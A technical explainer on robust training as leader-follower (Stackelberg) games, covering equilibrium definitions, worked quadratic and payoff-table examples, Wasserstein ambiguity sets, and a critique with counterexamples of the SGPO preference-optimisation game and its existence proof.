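# Robust training as a leader-follower (Stackelberg) game, and whether alternating best-response updates converge to an equilibrium

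## Leaders, followers and the two kinds of equilibrium

Robust training fits a model to the worst conditions it may meet within stated limits, rather than to the average conditions in its training data. An image classifier may face pictures that someone has slightly altered, a robot controller may face more friction than its simulator had, and a language model may have to learn from preference labels, some of which are wrong. In each case, the developer chooses a model first, and the worst case is then chosen in response to that model.

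In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it and responds. In robust training, the leader is the model or policy being trained, and the follower is an adversary, which may be a real attacker or only a mathematical stand-in for unfavorable conditions. Training usually alternates between improving the adversary against the current model and improving the model against the current adversary. This process may not converge, and if it does, it may not converge to the model the developer wanted.

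The best-known instance comes from image classification. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, u + δ, v) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, u is an input, v is its correct label and L is the loss, which is large when the network is badly wrong. The set S contains the perturbations δ that the attacker may add. For images, a common choice lets every pixel change by up to a small fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If training drives the whole expression close to zero, no attack in S does much harm on average, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. This guarantee doesn't cover perturbations outside S.

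### What each player takes for granted

Write x for the leader's move, y for the follower's, and f(x, y) for the leader's loss. The leader wants f small and the follower wants it large. (Work on reinforcement learning often has the leader maximise a reward instead, which flips the signs and changes nothing else.)

A best response is a move that is optimal for one player while the other player's move stays fixed. The leader's value function V gives the leader's result from each commitment once the follower has best-responded to it, so here V(x) = max_y f(x, y). A Stackelberg equilibrium pairs a commitment x* that minimises V with a follower best response y* to x*. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2020), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, call such a pair a global minimax point. A Nash equilibrium is a pair in which each move is a best response to the other:

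f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) for every x and y.

Both definitions place the same requirement on the follower, but they differ in how the leader evaluates a change in x. At a Nash equilibrium the leader compares choices of x with y held fixed, while at a Stackelberg equilibrium it accounts for how y would change in response.

A game is zero-sum if one player's loss is exactly the other's gain. In a zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium (x*, y*) is also a Stackelberg equilibrium, because V(x*) = f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*) ≤ V(x) for every x, so no other commitment beats x*. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff, 2019) proves a local version of this result for smooth games. The converse is false, as an example below will show.

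In a general-sum game, the players have separate objectives, which may conflict without being opposites. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, point out that a fraudster's profit is not the negative of an email provider's filtering performance, so a spam filter designed against an adversary that only wants it to fail is often too pessimistic. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, deliberately use a general-sum game. They reward the adversary for environments that defeat the current policy but that another, specially trained agent can solve, because a purely hostile adversary tends to produce environments from which no agent can learn.

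When the leader and follower have separate objectives, the leader can gain a good deal by committing to a strategy first. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a two-by-two example. Each cell shows the leader's payoff and then the follower's, and both players prefer higher payoffs.

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays A | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
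| Leader plays B | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader gets one more from A than from B. In simultaneous play the leader therefore picks A, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 2. Now suppose the leader can publicly commit to playing A with probability p. If p is below one half, the follower prefers B and the leader gets 3 + p. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent. If it breaks the tie in the leader's favor by playing B (the "strong" Stackelberg convention), the leader gets 3.5. If it plays A (the "weak" convention), the leader gets 1.5 and has no best commitment, because it can get as close to 3.5 as it likes without reaching it. Committing outright to B already yields 3, contrary to Garrido-Merchán's further claim that a leader restricted to deterministic moves captures none of the gain.

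Ties between the follower's best responses don't hurt the leader in a zero-sum game, because they all leave the leader with the same loss. If the follower's best response is always unique, there are no ties, and Huang and colleagues note that the leader then does at least as well at a Stackelberg equilibrium as at its best Nash equilibrium. This is because the leader could commit to its move from that Nash equilibrium, and the follower would reply with its own.

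### A quadratic game where the equilibria agree

Most of what can go right or wrong in these games already happens with one number per player. Let the leader minimise and the follower maximise

f(x, y) = (a/2)x² + bxy − (c/2)y².

The coefficient a sets the leader's penalty for moving away from zero on its own, c sets the follower's, and b measures how strongly the two moves interact. We assume c is positive, since otherwise the follower could generally increase f without limit.

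To find the follower's best response, hold x fixed and differentiate in y. The slope is bx − cy, which is zero at y = bx/c, and because f curves downward in y this point is a maximum. Substituting it back gives the value function:

V(x) = (a/2)x² + (b²/c)x² − (b²/(2c))x² = (a/2 + b²/(2c))x².

The extra term b²/(2c) accounts for the follower's response. With a = c = 1 and b = 2, a leader that commits to x = 1 would lose 0.5 if the follower stayed at y = 0, but the follower moves to y = 2, which raises the loss to 2.5.

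When a and c are both positive, V is an upward-opening parabola with its minimum at x = 0, where the follower's reply is y = 0, so the Stackelberg equilibrium is at zero. The Nash equilibrium also requires the leader to best-respond to y. The slope of f in x is ax + by, so the leader's best response is x = −by/a. Combining this with y = bx/c gives x = −(b²/(ac))x, and since b²/(ac) cannot be negative, the only solution is x = 0. The Nash equilibrium is therefore also at zero. Fiez and colleagues observe that the two equilibria coincide more generally in zero-sum games where f curves upward in the leader's move and downward in the follower's. The equilibrium stays at zero whatever the size of b, but whether players who take turns best-responding reach it depends on how large b is.

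### A quadratic game where order matters

Now set a = −1, b = 2 and c = 2:

f(x, y) = −(1/2)x² + 2xy − y².

The follower's best response is y = x, and the formula above gives V(x) = (1/2)x². The leader's best commitment is again x = 0, and the follower replies with y = 0, so (0, 0) is the Stackelberg equilibrium.

The point (0, 0) is not a Nash equilibrium. With y fixed at zero, the leader's loss is −(1/2)x², which falls as x moves away from zero in either direction and reaches −0.5 at x = 1. But if the follower can respond, it moves to y = 1 and the loss becomes −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5. The leader stays at zero because the follower's response would raise its loss, whereas the definition of Nash equilibrium holds the follower's move fixed. This game has no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, because for every fixed y the leader can keep lowering its loss by moving x further from zero.

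A Nash equilibrium at zero needs a ≥ 0, which restricts only the leader's curvature, while a unique Stackelberg equilibrium at zero needs only a + b²/c > 0. A strong enough interaction can therefore make up for a negative a. Jin and colleagues use a similar function, −x² + 5xy − y², to make the same distinction for local equilibria, and derive the condition for many variables, with matrices in place of a, b and c.

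The order of play also matters when both moves are confined to the interval from −1 to 1. If the leader goes first, the outcome is min_x max_y f = 0. If the follower goes first, the leader answers any y by choosing an end of the interval, so the follower can do no better than y = 0, and the outcome is max_y min_x f = −0.5. Each player therefore does better by 0.5 when moving last. Garrido-Merchán's remark that the asymmetry between leader and follower is immaterial in zero-sum games holds when the two orders give the same value, as they do in finite games with randomised moves, but not here if players commit to single points. Randomising would close the gap. If the leader could play x = 1 and x = −1 with equal chance, and the follower saw the odds but not the draw, the expected loss would be −0.5 − y², and the follower's best answer would be y = 0, which gives −0.5. But a trained network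 is ordinarily one fixed set of parameters, which an attacker may be able to probe at leisure, so the case without randomisation is usually the relevant one.

Brückner and Scheffer list three conditions that a learner relies on when it plays its Nash equilibrium move: the adversary must also play its part of the equilibrium, there must be only one equilibrium, and the adversary must know nothing about the model before acting. A spammer who sends test messages through the filter violates the third condition by learning about the model first.

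Researchers differ on what makes a training problem sequential. Garrido-Merchán classifies adversarial training by its schedule, as a Stackelberg game if the adversary trains to convergence before each model update and as a simultaneous game if the two update at the same rate. Huang and colleagues go by deployment, where somebody chooses a policy first and then tests it in uncertain conditions. Deployment is the better guide to which equilibrium the developer should want. The schedule affects which point a training run reaches, and that point may not be the equilibrium the developer wants.

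### From duopoly to adversarial training

Von Stackelberg described the model in 1934 for markets in which one firm sets its output before its rivals do. According to Basar and Olsder (1980), it entered control theory through Chen and Cruz in 1972 and Simaan and Cruz in 1973, who extended it to games that unfold over time. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, noted that a leader free to revise its plan partway through such a game will often want to, so the solution depends on the leader keeping to its original plan. Similarly, in the quadratic game with a = −1, a leader at zero facing y = 0 would like to move. Machine learning researchers took up the subject later, and at first mostly studied simultaneous games. Brückner and Scheffer cast the learner as leader in 2011. The min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues, which they place in a line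 of robust optimisation going back to the statistician Abraham Wald, also has a leader-follower order. Fiez and colleagues and Jin and colleagues then argued explicitly that this order should determine which equilibrium to look for. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, took the same view of classifiers with a fixed architecture, for which a Nash equilibrium in single networks need not exist.

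### Measuring how far the adversary may go

In many robust training problems, the follower picks a probability distribution over data from a set of allowed distributions, called the ambiguity set, rather than a number as in the quadratic games. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a game for language models that learn from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. The preference gap is the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. The policy leads, and the adversary replies with the worst distribution of gaps within a set distance of the one the policy produces on the data.

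The distance is the Wasserstein distance (of order one), the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Suppose a dataset has two pairs, with gaps 0 and 2, each with probability one half, and another distribution puts probability one half on each of −1 and 1. Moving 0 to −1 and 2 to 1 gives an average distance of ½·1 + ½·1 = 1. Moving 0 to 1 and 2 to −1 gives ½·1 + ½·3 = 2. The Wasserstein distance is the smaller of these, 1.

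A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of a central one. With ε = 0.1, the adversary in this example could lower both gaps by 0.1, lower one gap by 0.2 and leave the other alone, or move a hundredth of the total probability a distance of 10. All three changes are the same size in Wasserstein distance. A small radius therefore rules out large errors that are common but allows large errors that are rare, which may or may not be how labelling mistakes behave.

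### Fixed points and the three questions

An update rule takes the current pair of moves to the next pair, and a fixed point is a pair that the rule leaves unchanged. A rule is a contraction if there is a constant k below one such that, for any two starting pairs, one update leaves them at most k times as far apart as before. For example, "halve the number and add one" is a contraction with k = ½. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5 and so on, approaching its fixed point, 2. By Banach's theorem, a contraction on a complete space (one with no gaps where limits should be) has exactly one fixed point, and repeated updates approach it from any start.

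That theorem does not involve payoffs, so one must still prove that the update rule's fixed point is the equilibrium sought in the game. In alternating best response, each player in turn fully optimises against the other's latest move. Its fixed points are by definition pairs of mutual best responses, which are Nash equilibria. In the quadratic game with a = −1, the method cannot stay at the Stackelberg equilibrium even if it starts there, although suitable small gradient steps can.

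Anyone who sets up a robust training game, or reads a claim about one, therefore has three questions to answer, and answering one does not answer the others. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) treat them separately for a game between two language-model policies. They establish that an equilibrium exists, add regularisation to make it unique, and then analyse a specific algorithm. Chu and colleagues also prove existence in its own theorem, but their convergence theorem combines the claims that the updates converge and that their limit is the equilibrium.

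- Existence: does the game have a Stackelberg equilibrium, given the moves open to each player and the way the payoff depends on them?
- Convergence: do the chosen updates settle down, and from which starting points?
- Correctness of the limit: is the point where they settle a Stackelberg equilibrium, so that the leader's commitment there minimises V?

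## Writing the game down: what the adversary may change and how the payoff depends on it

The answers to these three questions depend on four choices in writing the game: who moves first, what the follower may change, what each player optimises, and whether the leader's move alters the follower's options. A poor choice can leave one player with nothing to optimise, or give the robust problem the same solution as the ordinary one. One published game for training language models has both faults in its idealised form, and a small change to the payoff removes them.

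### Who moves first

In most robust training the policy leads, but some recent work reverses the order. In *Learning to Re-Draft* (2026), which concerns diffusion models for text, the leader chooses how to corrupt the training sequences, and the follower is the model that learns to restore them. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026), the leader picks instructions and several language models train on them.

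Both orders make sense, because whoever chooses the training data moves before the model that learns from it. But in the reversed game, the equilibrium gives the best choice of data, and the trained model is only a best response to that choice. The model is therefore not guaranteed to be robust to an adversary that arrives later. If the leader's score depended on how well the follower restored the leader's own corruptions, the leader could do well by choosing easy ones. *Learning to Re-Draft* avoids this by scoring every leader on one fixed reference distribution.

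*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys other arrangements. In one, the language model leads and the reward model that scores it follows, which suits a project that will retrain its reward model on the new language model's outputs. The paper classes games between a defending model and an attacker that writes harmful prompts as simultaneous, because both update within a round. Once the defender is released, however, attackers can study it before writing their prompts, so the defender is the leader.

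### What the follower may change

The narrowest option is to let the follower perturb individual inputs, as in the image attacks of Mądry and colleagues. This fits a real attacker who controls one input at a time and has a known limit, but not cases where every input is genuine and the mix of inputs has changed.

For a changed mixture, the follower can reweight the data instead. It chooses weights q₁, …, qₙ that sum to one, and the leader solves

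min_θ max_{q ∈ Q} Σᵢ qᵢ Lᵢ(θ),

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i and Q contains the permitted weights. Suppose a tenth of the recordings in a speech dataset come from speakers with a particular accent. A follower that may raise their share to a half will make the leader attend to them. It can't invent a recording, however, so reweighting gives no protection against an accent that is missing from the data.

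A follower that moves a distribution within a Wasserstein ball can create new points as well as change the frequency of old ones. This model suits cases where the developer can estimate the average size of the errors but doesn't know their form in advance. The developer must choose a distance that reflects real errors.

The follower may also reply to the leader's individual outputs. For example, one language model writes a response, and a second model sees it and writes another. The follower then needs a policy that specifies a reply to every response the leader might give. This is the natural choice when users, critics or competing systems will react to individual outputs.

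### What each player wants

In a zero-sum game, V is the leader's worst case over everything the follower may do, so the resulting guarantee is easy to state. To steer the follower away from situations in which no policy can succeed, Huang and colleagues use a general-sum game in which it maximises

μ · (−R(θ, ψ)) + (1 − μ) · R*(ψ),

where R(θ, ψ) is the return of policy θ in environment ψ, R*(ψ) is the best return that any policy could get there, and μ lies between 0 and 1. Take one environment where every policy scores 0, and another where the best possible score is 10 and the current policy scores 4. With μ = 1 the game is zero-sum, and the follower picks the impossible environment, where the leader has nothing to learn. With μ = ½ it picks the second, because the policy falls short of the best score by 6 there and by 0 in the first. In exchange, the leader gives up the worst-case guarantee: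 its equilibrium result now holds against the environment the follower prefers, and others may be worse.

The shortfall from the best possible result is called regret, and it can also serve as the payoff of a zero-sum game. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use it where a policy trains against a learned reward model that may be wrong. They solve

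min_π max_P [ max_β J_P(β) − J_P(π) ].

Here P is a distribution over reward functions within a fixed Wasserstein distance of the learned one, J_P(π) is the expected reward of policy π under P, and β is the policy one would pick if P were known.

Minimising worst-case regret can give a different policy from maximising worst-case reward, even with only two responses. Suppose the learned rewards are 1 and 0, and the adversary can change them by at most 2 in total. A policy that gives the first response with probability p has worst-case regret 3 − 3p when p is at most ¾, and p when p is larger, so worst-case regret is lowest at p = ¾. Worst-case reward is highest at p = ½, which ignores the reward model's ranking of the responses. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary robust optimisation is too pessimistic for this reason, and in their benchmark it did worse than training with no robustness.

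### Whether the leader's move changes the follower's options

A fixed ambiguity set stays the same whatever the leader does. Wang and colleagues' set is fixed because they centre it on the learned rewards. The alternative is a coupled constraint, which limits the follower's choices depending on what the leader chooses. Coupling arises naturally when the adversary attacks something the policy produces, such as its preference gaps.

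Coupled constraints make it harder to interpret "hold the follower's move fixed and improve the leader's", because the follower's old move may no longer be allowed after the leader changes its policy. Describing the follower's move differently sometimes removes this difficulty. For example, a follower with a budget of 0.2 can "lower this gap by 0.2" under any policy, but it can "make this gap 1.8" only if the policy's gap is already within 0.2 of 1.8.

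### A policy against a distribution of gaps

Chu and colleagues call their game Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization, or SGPO. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Each pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. The reward that a policy π implies for a response y is β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a positive constant. The preference gap of a pair is therefore

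g(π) = β log(π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)).

DPO maximizes the average of log σ(g) over the data, where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). The function log σ is always negative. It is close to zero when the policy clearly favors the preferred response and falls almost linearly when the policy clearly favors the rejected one.

SGPO adds an adversary that may alter the distribution of gaps:

max_π min_{P : W(P, P̂_π) ≤ ε} E_{ξ∼P}[log σ(ξ)].

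P̂_π is the distribution of gaps that π produces on the data, W is the Wasserstein distance, and ξ is a gap drawn from the adversary's distribution P. The constraint is coupled because the ball is centred on P̂_π and moves with the policy. Gaps are practical to work with because they reduce each pair to one number, which avoids having to define a distance between texts, and because a wrong label shows up as a gap with the wrong sign. Cai and colleagues classify the game as "orderly cooperation", which is an odd label because the follower's aim is the exact opposite of the leader's.

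### A policy against a replying policy

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, set up a game between two policies, which they abbreviate to SLHF. The leader π writes a response y to a prompt x. The follower ω sees both and writes an alternative y′. Write p(y ≻ y′ | x) for the probability that a person prefers y to y′. The game is

max_π min_ω E_x [ E_{y∼π} ( E_{y′∼ω(·|x,y)} p(y ≻ y′ | x) + τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref) ) − τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) ].

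The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The two KL terms, weighted by τ_L and τ_F, penalise each player for moving away from a reference policy. Without them, the leader looks for the response least likely to lose to its strongest rival.

The game is most useful when preferences form a cycle. In the example that Pásztor and colleagues take from Condorcet, three groups of people rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. If the groups make up 40%, 35% and 25% of the population, then 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A scoring system can't represent this cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. A reward model fitted to such data will favor one option or another depending on which pairs the annotators compared.

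| Leader's response | Follower's best reply | Share preferring the leader's response |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | 40% |
| B | A | 35% |
| C | B | 25% |

The leader chooses A because A loses by the smallest margin. If the two players moved simultaneously, the Nash equilibrium would be to choose A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and each side would win half the time.

This differs from the usual Stackelberg game, in which the follower sees the leader's policy but not the response drawn from it. There, the leader could commit to the 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 mixture and win half the time whatever the follower did. Here, the follower sees the actual response and always has a reply that beats it, so randomising gains the leader nothing. Seeing the response raises the follower's win rate by ten percentage points.

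A follower with that advantage is a realistic opponent if somebody will compare each output with a better alternative. Pásztor and colleagues also use the follower constructively, to provide another answer when a user dislikes the first and asks again. The follower's replies go from A to C to B and back to A, so three answers cover every option. Three independent draws from a uniform mixture would include a given user's favorite only 70% of the time.

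### A policy against a search for disagreement

The game of Formenti and colleagues has the same order of moves and a different payoff. They train several preference models on separate parts of the data, and measure how much the models' predictions differ on a comparison:

min_π max_ω E_{x, y∼π, y′∼ω(·|x,y)} [ Var_i pᵢ(y ≻ y′ | x) ] + τ_L KL(π ‖ π_ref) − τ_F KL(ω ‖ ω_ref),

where pᵢ is the prediction of model i and Var_i is the variance across the models. The follower looks for a reply that divides the models, and the leader looks for a response that no reply can make divisive. The aim is to find comparisons that the preference models probably get wrong, so that people can label them.

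The leader moves too because a follower facing a fixed leader might learn tricks that work only against that leader's habits. The KL term stops the follower from always choosing the single most divisive reply. Its best response gives each reply a probability proportional to

ω_ref(y′|x, y) · exp(Var(x, y, y′)/τ_F).

Suppose the reference policy finds two replies equally likely, and their variances are 0.04 and 0.01. The follower picks the higher-variance reply about 95% of the time when τ_F = 0.01 and about 57% of the time when τ_F = 0.1. A large τ_F therefore makes the adversary weaker as well as more fluent, and the leader's guarantee applies only to that weaker adversary.

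Variance also misses errors that all the models share. If five models predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, the variance is 0.128. If all five predict 0.9 but people prefer the other response, the variance is zero and the follower gains nothing by finding the error. Formenti and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, but use disagreement because they can compute it without asking anyone for a label.

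### Does each player's payoff depend on its own move?

One can test whether a player affects the payoff by holding the other player's move fixed and varying the player's own. In both SLHF and the disagreement game, the leader can change the payoff by choosing a different response, and the follower can change it by replying differently.

SGPO fails for the leader because the leader's payoff, E_{ξ∼P}[log σ(ξ)], doesn't contain π once P is fixed. P already specifies the gaps, so a carefully trained model, an untrained one and one that writes gibberish all receive the same payoff.

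The policy affects the full max-min problem through the centre of the ball. A policy with larger gaps on the data forces the adversary to start from a better distribution, which raises the leader's value function V. But a leader best-responding to a fixed P is indifferent between policies, which is a problem for the proof that alternating updates converge.

The same fault undermines the regret guarantee. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version claims regret of order ε within the Wasserstein ball, and the paper's theorem gives a bound of 2ε. A policy's regret at P is the best payoff any policy could get at P minus the payoff it gets there. With the payoff as printed, these two payoffs are equal, so every policy has exactly zero regret. The 2ε bound therefore holds even for an untrained model. The claimed advantage over DPO can't hold on this measure, because DPO's regret is also zero.

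Wang and colleagues' regret doesn't have this problem. Their adversary chooses the rewards, but the policy still determines which responses receive them, so J_P(π) changes with π even when P is fixed.

### Does the robust problem differ from the ordinary one?

A robust problem can have a sound payoff and still yield the same policy as ordinary training. Without its KL terms, SLHF does this when one response beats every other. The leader chooses that response, and the follower's best reply is to repeat it, which wins half the time. The follower changes the leader's choice only when no such response exists.

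In the disagreement game, the ordinary problem is to minimise average disagreement with replies from the reference policy. Suppose that policy picks between two replies with equal chance. One response has a variance of 0 against the first reply and 0.10 against the second, while another response has 0.06 against both. The leader would choose the first response in the ordinary problem because its average is lower, at 0.05. An unrestrained follower would always pick the reply with the higher variance, so the leader would switch to the second response, which has the lower maximum.

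In SGPO the adversary can lower the leader's payoff by almost ε, whatever the policy is. The slope of log σ is always below one, so lowering a gap by some distance lowers log σ by less than that distance. Moving the whole distribution an average distance of ε therefore lowers the payoff by at most ε. The adversary gets close to this limit by moving a very small amount of probability to very negative gaps, where the slope is nearly one. For example, on a dataset of two pairs with gaps 0 and 2, the DPO objective is −0.410, and an adversary with ε = 0.1 can lower it to almost −0.510.

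| Adversary's move | Fall in the objective |
|---|---|
| Lower both gaps by 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Lower the gap of 0 by 0.2 | 0.052 |
| Move 1% of the probability from 0 to −10 | 0.093 |
| Move 0.1% of the probability from 0 to −100 | 0.099 |

The same reasoning applies to any dataset and any ε. If gaps may take any real value, the worst case equals the DPO objective minus ε. Subtracting the same ε for every policy doesn't change their ranking, so SGPO and DPO have the same optimal policies, and no measure of performance, including a better definition of regret, can distinguish them. The adversary can approach this worst case but not reach it, so it has no exact best response, which matters for whether an equilibrium exists.

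The answer changes if every gap must stay between −5 and 5. The adversary can no longer shift probability out to where the slope is almost one, so it does best by moving some probability from the lowest gap down to −5. The damage now depends on how low that gap was to begin with. We can compare two policies on a dataset of two pairs, again with ε = 0.1.

| Gaps under the policy | DPO objective | Worst case, no limit | Worst case, limit of ±5 |
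|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 4 | −0.3556 | −0.4556 | −0.4419 |
| 0.85 and 0.85 | −0.3559 | −0.4559 | −0.4354 |

The first policy scores slightly better under DPO and the unlimited game, but the second scores better under the limited game because it has no weak pair for the adversary to exploit. This advantage shrinks as the interval widens, and at ±500 the first policy is ahead again. The limit can therefore change which policy ranks higher, so a developer should choose and report it as carefully as ε. Even without an adversary, clipping stops the policy from gaining by pushing a gap beyond the limit.

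Chu and colleagues' algorithm computes the worst case with a finite program, an optimisation problem with finitely many unknowns. The program gives an explicit list of altered gaps and weights on which the policy can train, whereas the formula for the unlimited game gives only the DPO objective and a constant. Any difference from DPO in a real run must therefore come from the program's limits and approximations, or from other parts of the training procedure, such as having the model label new data for itself. Neither clipping nor a finite program fixes the first fault, because with P fixed the payoff still doesn't contain the policy.

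### A repaired payoff

Both faults disappear if the follower chooses how far to lower each pair's gap, instead of choosing the final distribution. Let gᵢ(π) be the gap of pair i among n pairs, and let sᵢ be the amount by which the follower lowers it. The repaired game is

max_π min_s (1/n) Σᵢ log σ(gᵢ(π) − sᵢ), subject to 0 ≤ sᵢ ≤ c and (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ ≤ ε.

The payoff now depends on both the policy and the shifts. A policy that raises a gap improves the payoff when the shifts are fixed, and a larger shift worsens it when the policy is fixed. The constraint is no longer coupled, because the adversary can choose from the same shifts against every policy.

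Without the cap c, the second fault returns. The slope of log σ is steeper at lower gaps, so the follower gains more from each further unit of shift on a pair it has already lowered. It therefore puts its whole budget on the pair with the lowest gap. (Wang and colleagues find the same pattern in one version of their game, where the adversary can put its entire budget on a single response.) With 10,000 pairs and ε = 0.1, the follower could lower one gap by 1,000. That would reduce the average log σ by almost exactly 0.1 for any ordinary policy, so the payoff would again be DPO minus a constant.

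With the cap, the follower lowers the weakest pairs by c each until it has used the budget, which covers a fraction ε/c of the data. For the two policies in the last table, setting c = 1 and ε = 0.5 lets the follower lower one of the two gaps by 1. The payoff falls to −0.666 for the policy with gaps 0 and 4, but only to −0.563 for the policy with two gaps of 0.85. The second policy now scores clearly higher on the robust objective, though it scores slightly lower on the DPO objective.

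A developer can choose c and ε from a rough estimate of label noise. Swapping the labels on a pair turns a gap of 2 into −2, a shift of 4. If about 5% of the labels are wrong and a typical gap is 2, then c = 4 and ε = 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 are reasonable starting values. These values are still pessimistic, because the follower chooses which 5% to attack, while real mistakes don't all fall on the pairs where the policy is weakest.

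The repaired payoff also allows a meaningful definition of regret. Write J(π, s) for the payoff and π_D for the optimal DPO policy, assuming one exists. Since the shifts average at most ε and the slope of log σ is below one, no policy's payoff falls by more than ε. For any other policy π′,

J(π′, s) ≤ J(π′, 0) ≤ J(π_D, 0) ≤ J(π_D, s) + ε.

The regret of ordinary DPO is therefore at most ε. If the follower may raise gaps as well as lower them, the same argument gives a bound of 2ε. The robust policy satisfies these bounds too, so a regret bound of order ε is no evidence that robust training has helped. Evidence of a benefit has to come from the worst-case payoff itself, as in the comparison of −0.563 with −0.666.

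One more rewriting makes the game easier to analyse. Instead of a shift, let the follower choose a probability wᵢ that pair i is lowered by the full amount c:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ (1 − wᵢ) log σ(gᵢ(π)) + wᵢ log σ(gᵢ(π) − c) ], with 0 ≤ wᵢ ≤ 1 and (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ ε/c.

When the budget covers a whole number of pairs, the worst case is the same as before. The payoff is now linear in the follower's choice. It is also concave (it curves downward) in the leader's choice if the policy has a separate adjustable score for every response and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax, because each gap is then a difference of two scores plus a constant. The payoff is generally not concave in the parameters of a neural network, which shares them across all responses.

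## Proving that an equilibrium exists

To prove that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists, one must show that the leader has a best commitment and that the follower has a best response to it. The standard proof first shows that every commitment has a best response, then that the leader's value function V is lower semicontinuous (it never jumps upward at a limit point), and concludes that V has a minimum. Chu and colleagues use this approach for SGPO, their game between a policy and a distribution of preference gaps. Their proof fails at the first step, and the theorem is false as stated.

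### The standard argument

Once the leader has committed to x, the follower looks for a permitted y that maximizes f(x, y), but there may be no such y. For example, if f(x, y) = y and the follower may choose any number strictly below 1, it can always choose a larger one. Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that a maximizing y exists when f is continuous in y and the set of permitted moves is compact, meaning that every sequence of moves in the set has a subsequence converging to a move in the set. For moves described by finitely many numbers, compact means closed and bounded. Whether a set of probability distributions is compact depends on the definition of convergence.

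By Berge's maximum theorem, V(x) = max_y f(x, y) is continuous if f is jointly continuous in x and y and the follower's set of permitted moves is compact and changes continuously with x. Continuous change means that moves can't suddenly appear at some x when nothing close to them is permitted at nearby values of x, and that moves permitted at nearby values can't suddenly disappear at x. A set that doesn't depend on x always meets this condition, but a set defined by a constraint that couples the two players' moves may not.

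When the follower's available moves change suddenly, only the appearance of new moves can leave the leader without a best commitment. Suppose the leader chooses a filter level x between 0 and 1, which adds x to its loss, and any positive level stops an attack that would add 1. Then V(x) = x for every positive x, but V(0) = 1. The leader can bring its loss as close to 0 as it likes by lowering x, but it has no best commitment because there is no smallest positive x. If moves instead disappear at some x, V drops there, and the leader can choose that x.

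Once V is continuous, Weierstrass's theorem guarantees that the leader has a best commitment, provided the leader's set of moves is compact. In training problems, that set is often not compact. With a single preference pair, the DPO objective log σ(g) rises towards 0 as the gap g grows but never reaches it, so an unrestricted policy has no optimum even without an adversary. Chu and colleagues assume a compact set of policies, and remark that gradient-based training doesn't typically push parameters to infinity. But if g is itself the parameter in this example, gradient steps increase it without bound, though slowly, and it reaches about 14 after a million steps of size 1. The result of a run of ordinary length therefore depends on when the run ends, and the optimum in the theorem depends on the bound that the developer chose.

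Gao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to image classifiers. They keep every network parameter between −E and E, which makes the leader's set compact. Their adversary chooses a function that assigns each image a perturbation of limited size. They measure the distance between two such functions by their largest difference over all images, and under this distance the set of functions is not compact. They therefore find the worst perturbation of each image separately, within a small compact ball, and combine the results into one function. The argument does not require the loss to be convex (to curve upward) in the parameters, so it covers networks of any fixed architecture.

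### Why the SGPO theorem fails

SGPO's existence theorem assumes that the set of policies is compact, that rewards vary continuously with the policy, and that the adversary's gaps can take any real value. To show that the adversary has a best response, Chu and colleagues first argue that its Wasserstein ball is compact when convergence is measured in Wasserstein distance.

The reference model gives a counterexample. When the policy equals its reference, it implies a reward of 0 for every response, so every gap is 0 and the ball is centered on the distribution with all its probability at 0. For n = 1, 2, 3, …, let Pₙ put probability ε/n on −n and the rest on 0. Its Wasserstein distance from the center is (ε/n)·n = ε, so every Pₙ lies in the ball. As n grows, the probability at 0 tends to 1, so the only possible limit is the center. But every Pₙ is at distance ε from the center, so no subsequence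 converges in Wasserstein distance and the ball is not compact.

The same sequence shows what happens to the payoff:

E_{ξ∼Pₙ}[log σ(ξ)] = log ½ − ε + (ε/n)(log 2 − log(1 + e⁻ⁿ)).

The last term is always positive and shrinks towards zero as n grows. With ε = 0.1, the payoff falls from −0.7552 at n = 1 to −0.7862 at n = 10 and −0.7925 at n = 100, approaching −0.7931 without reaching it.

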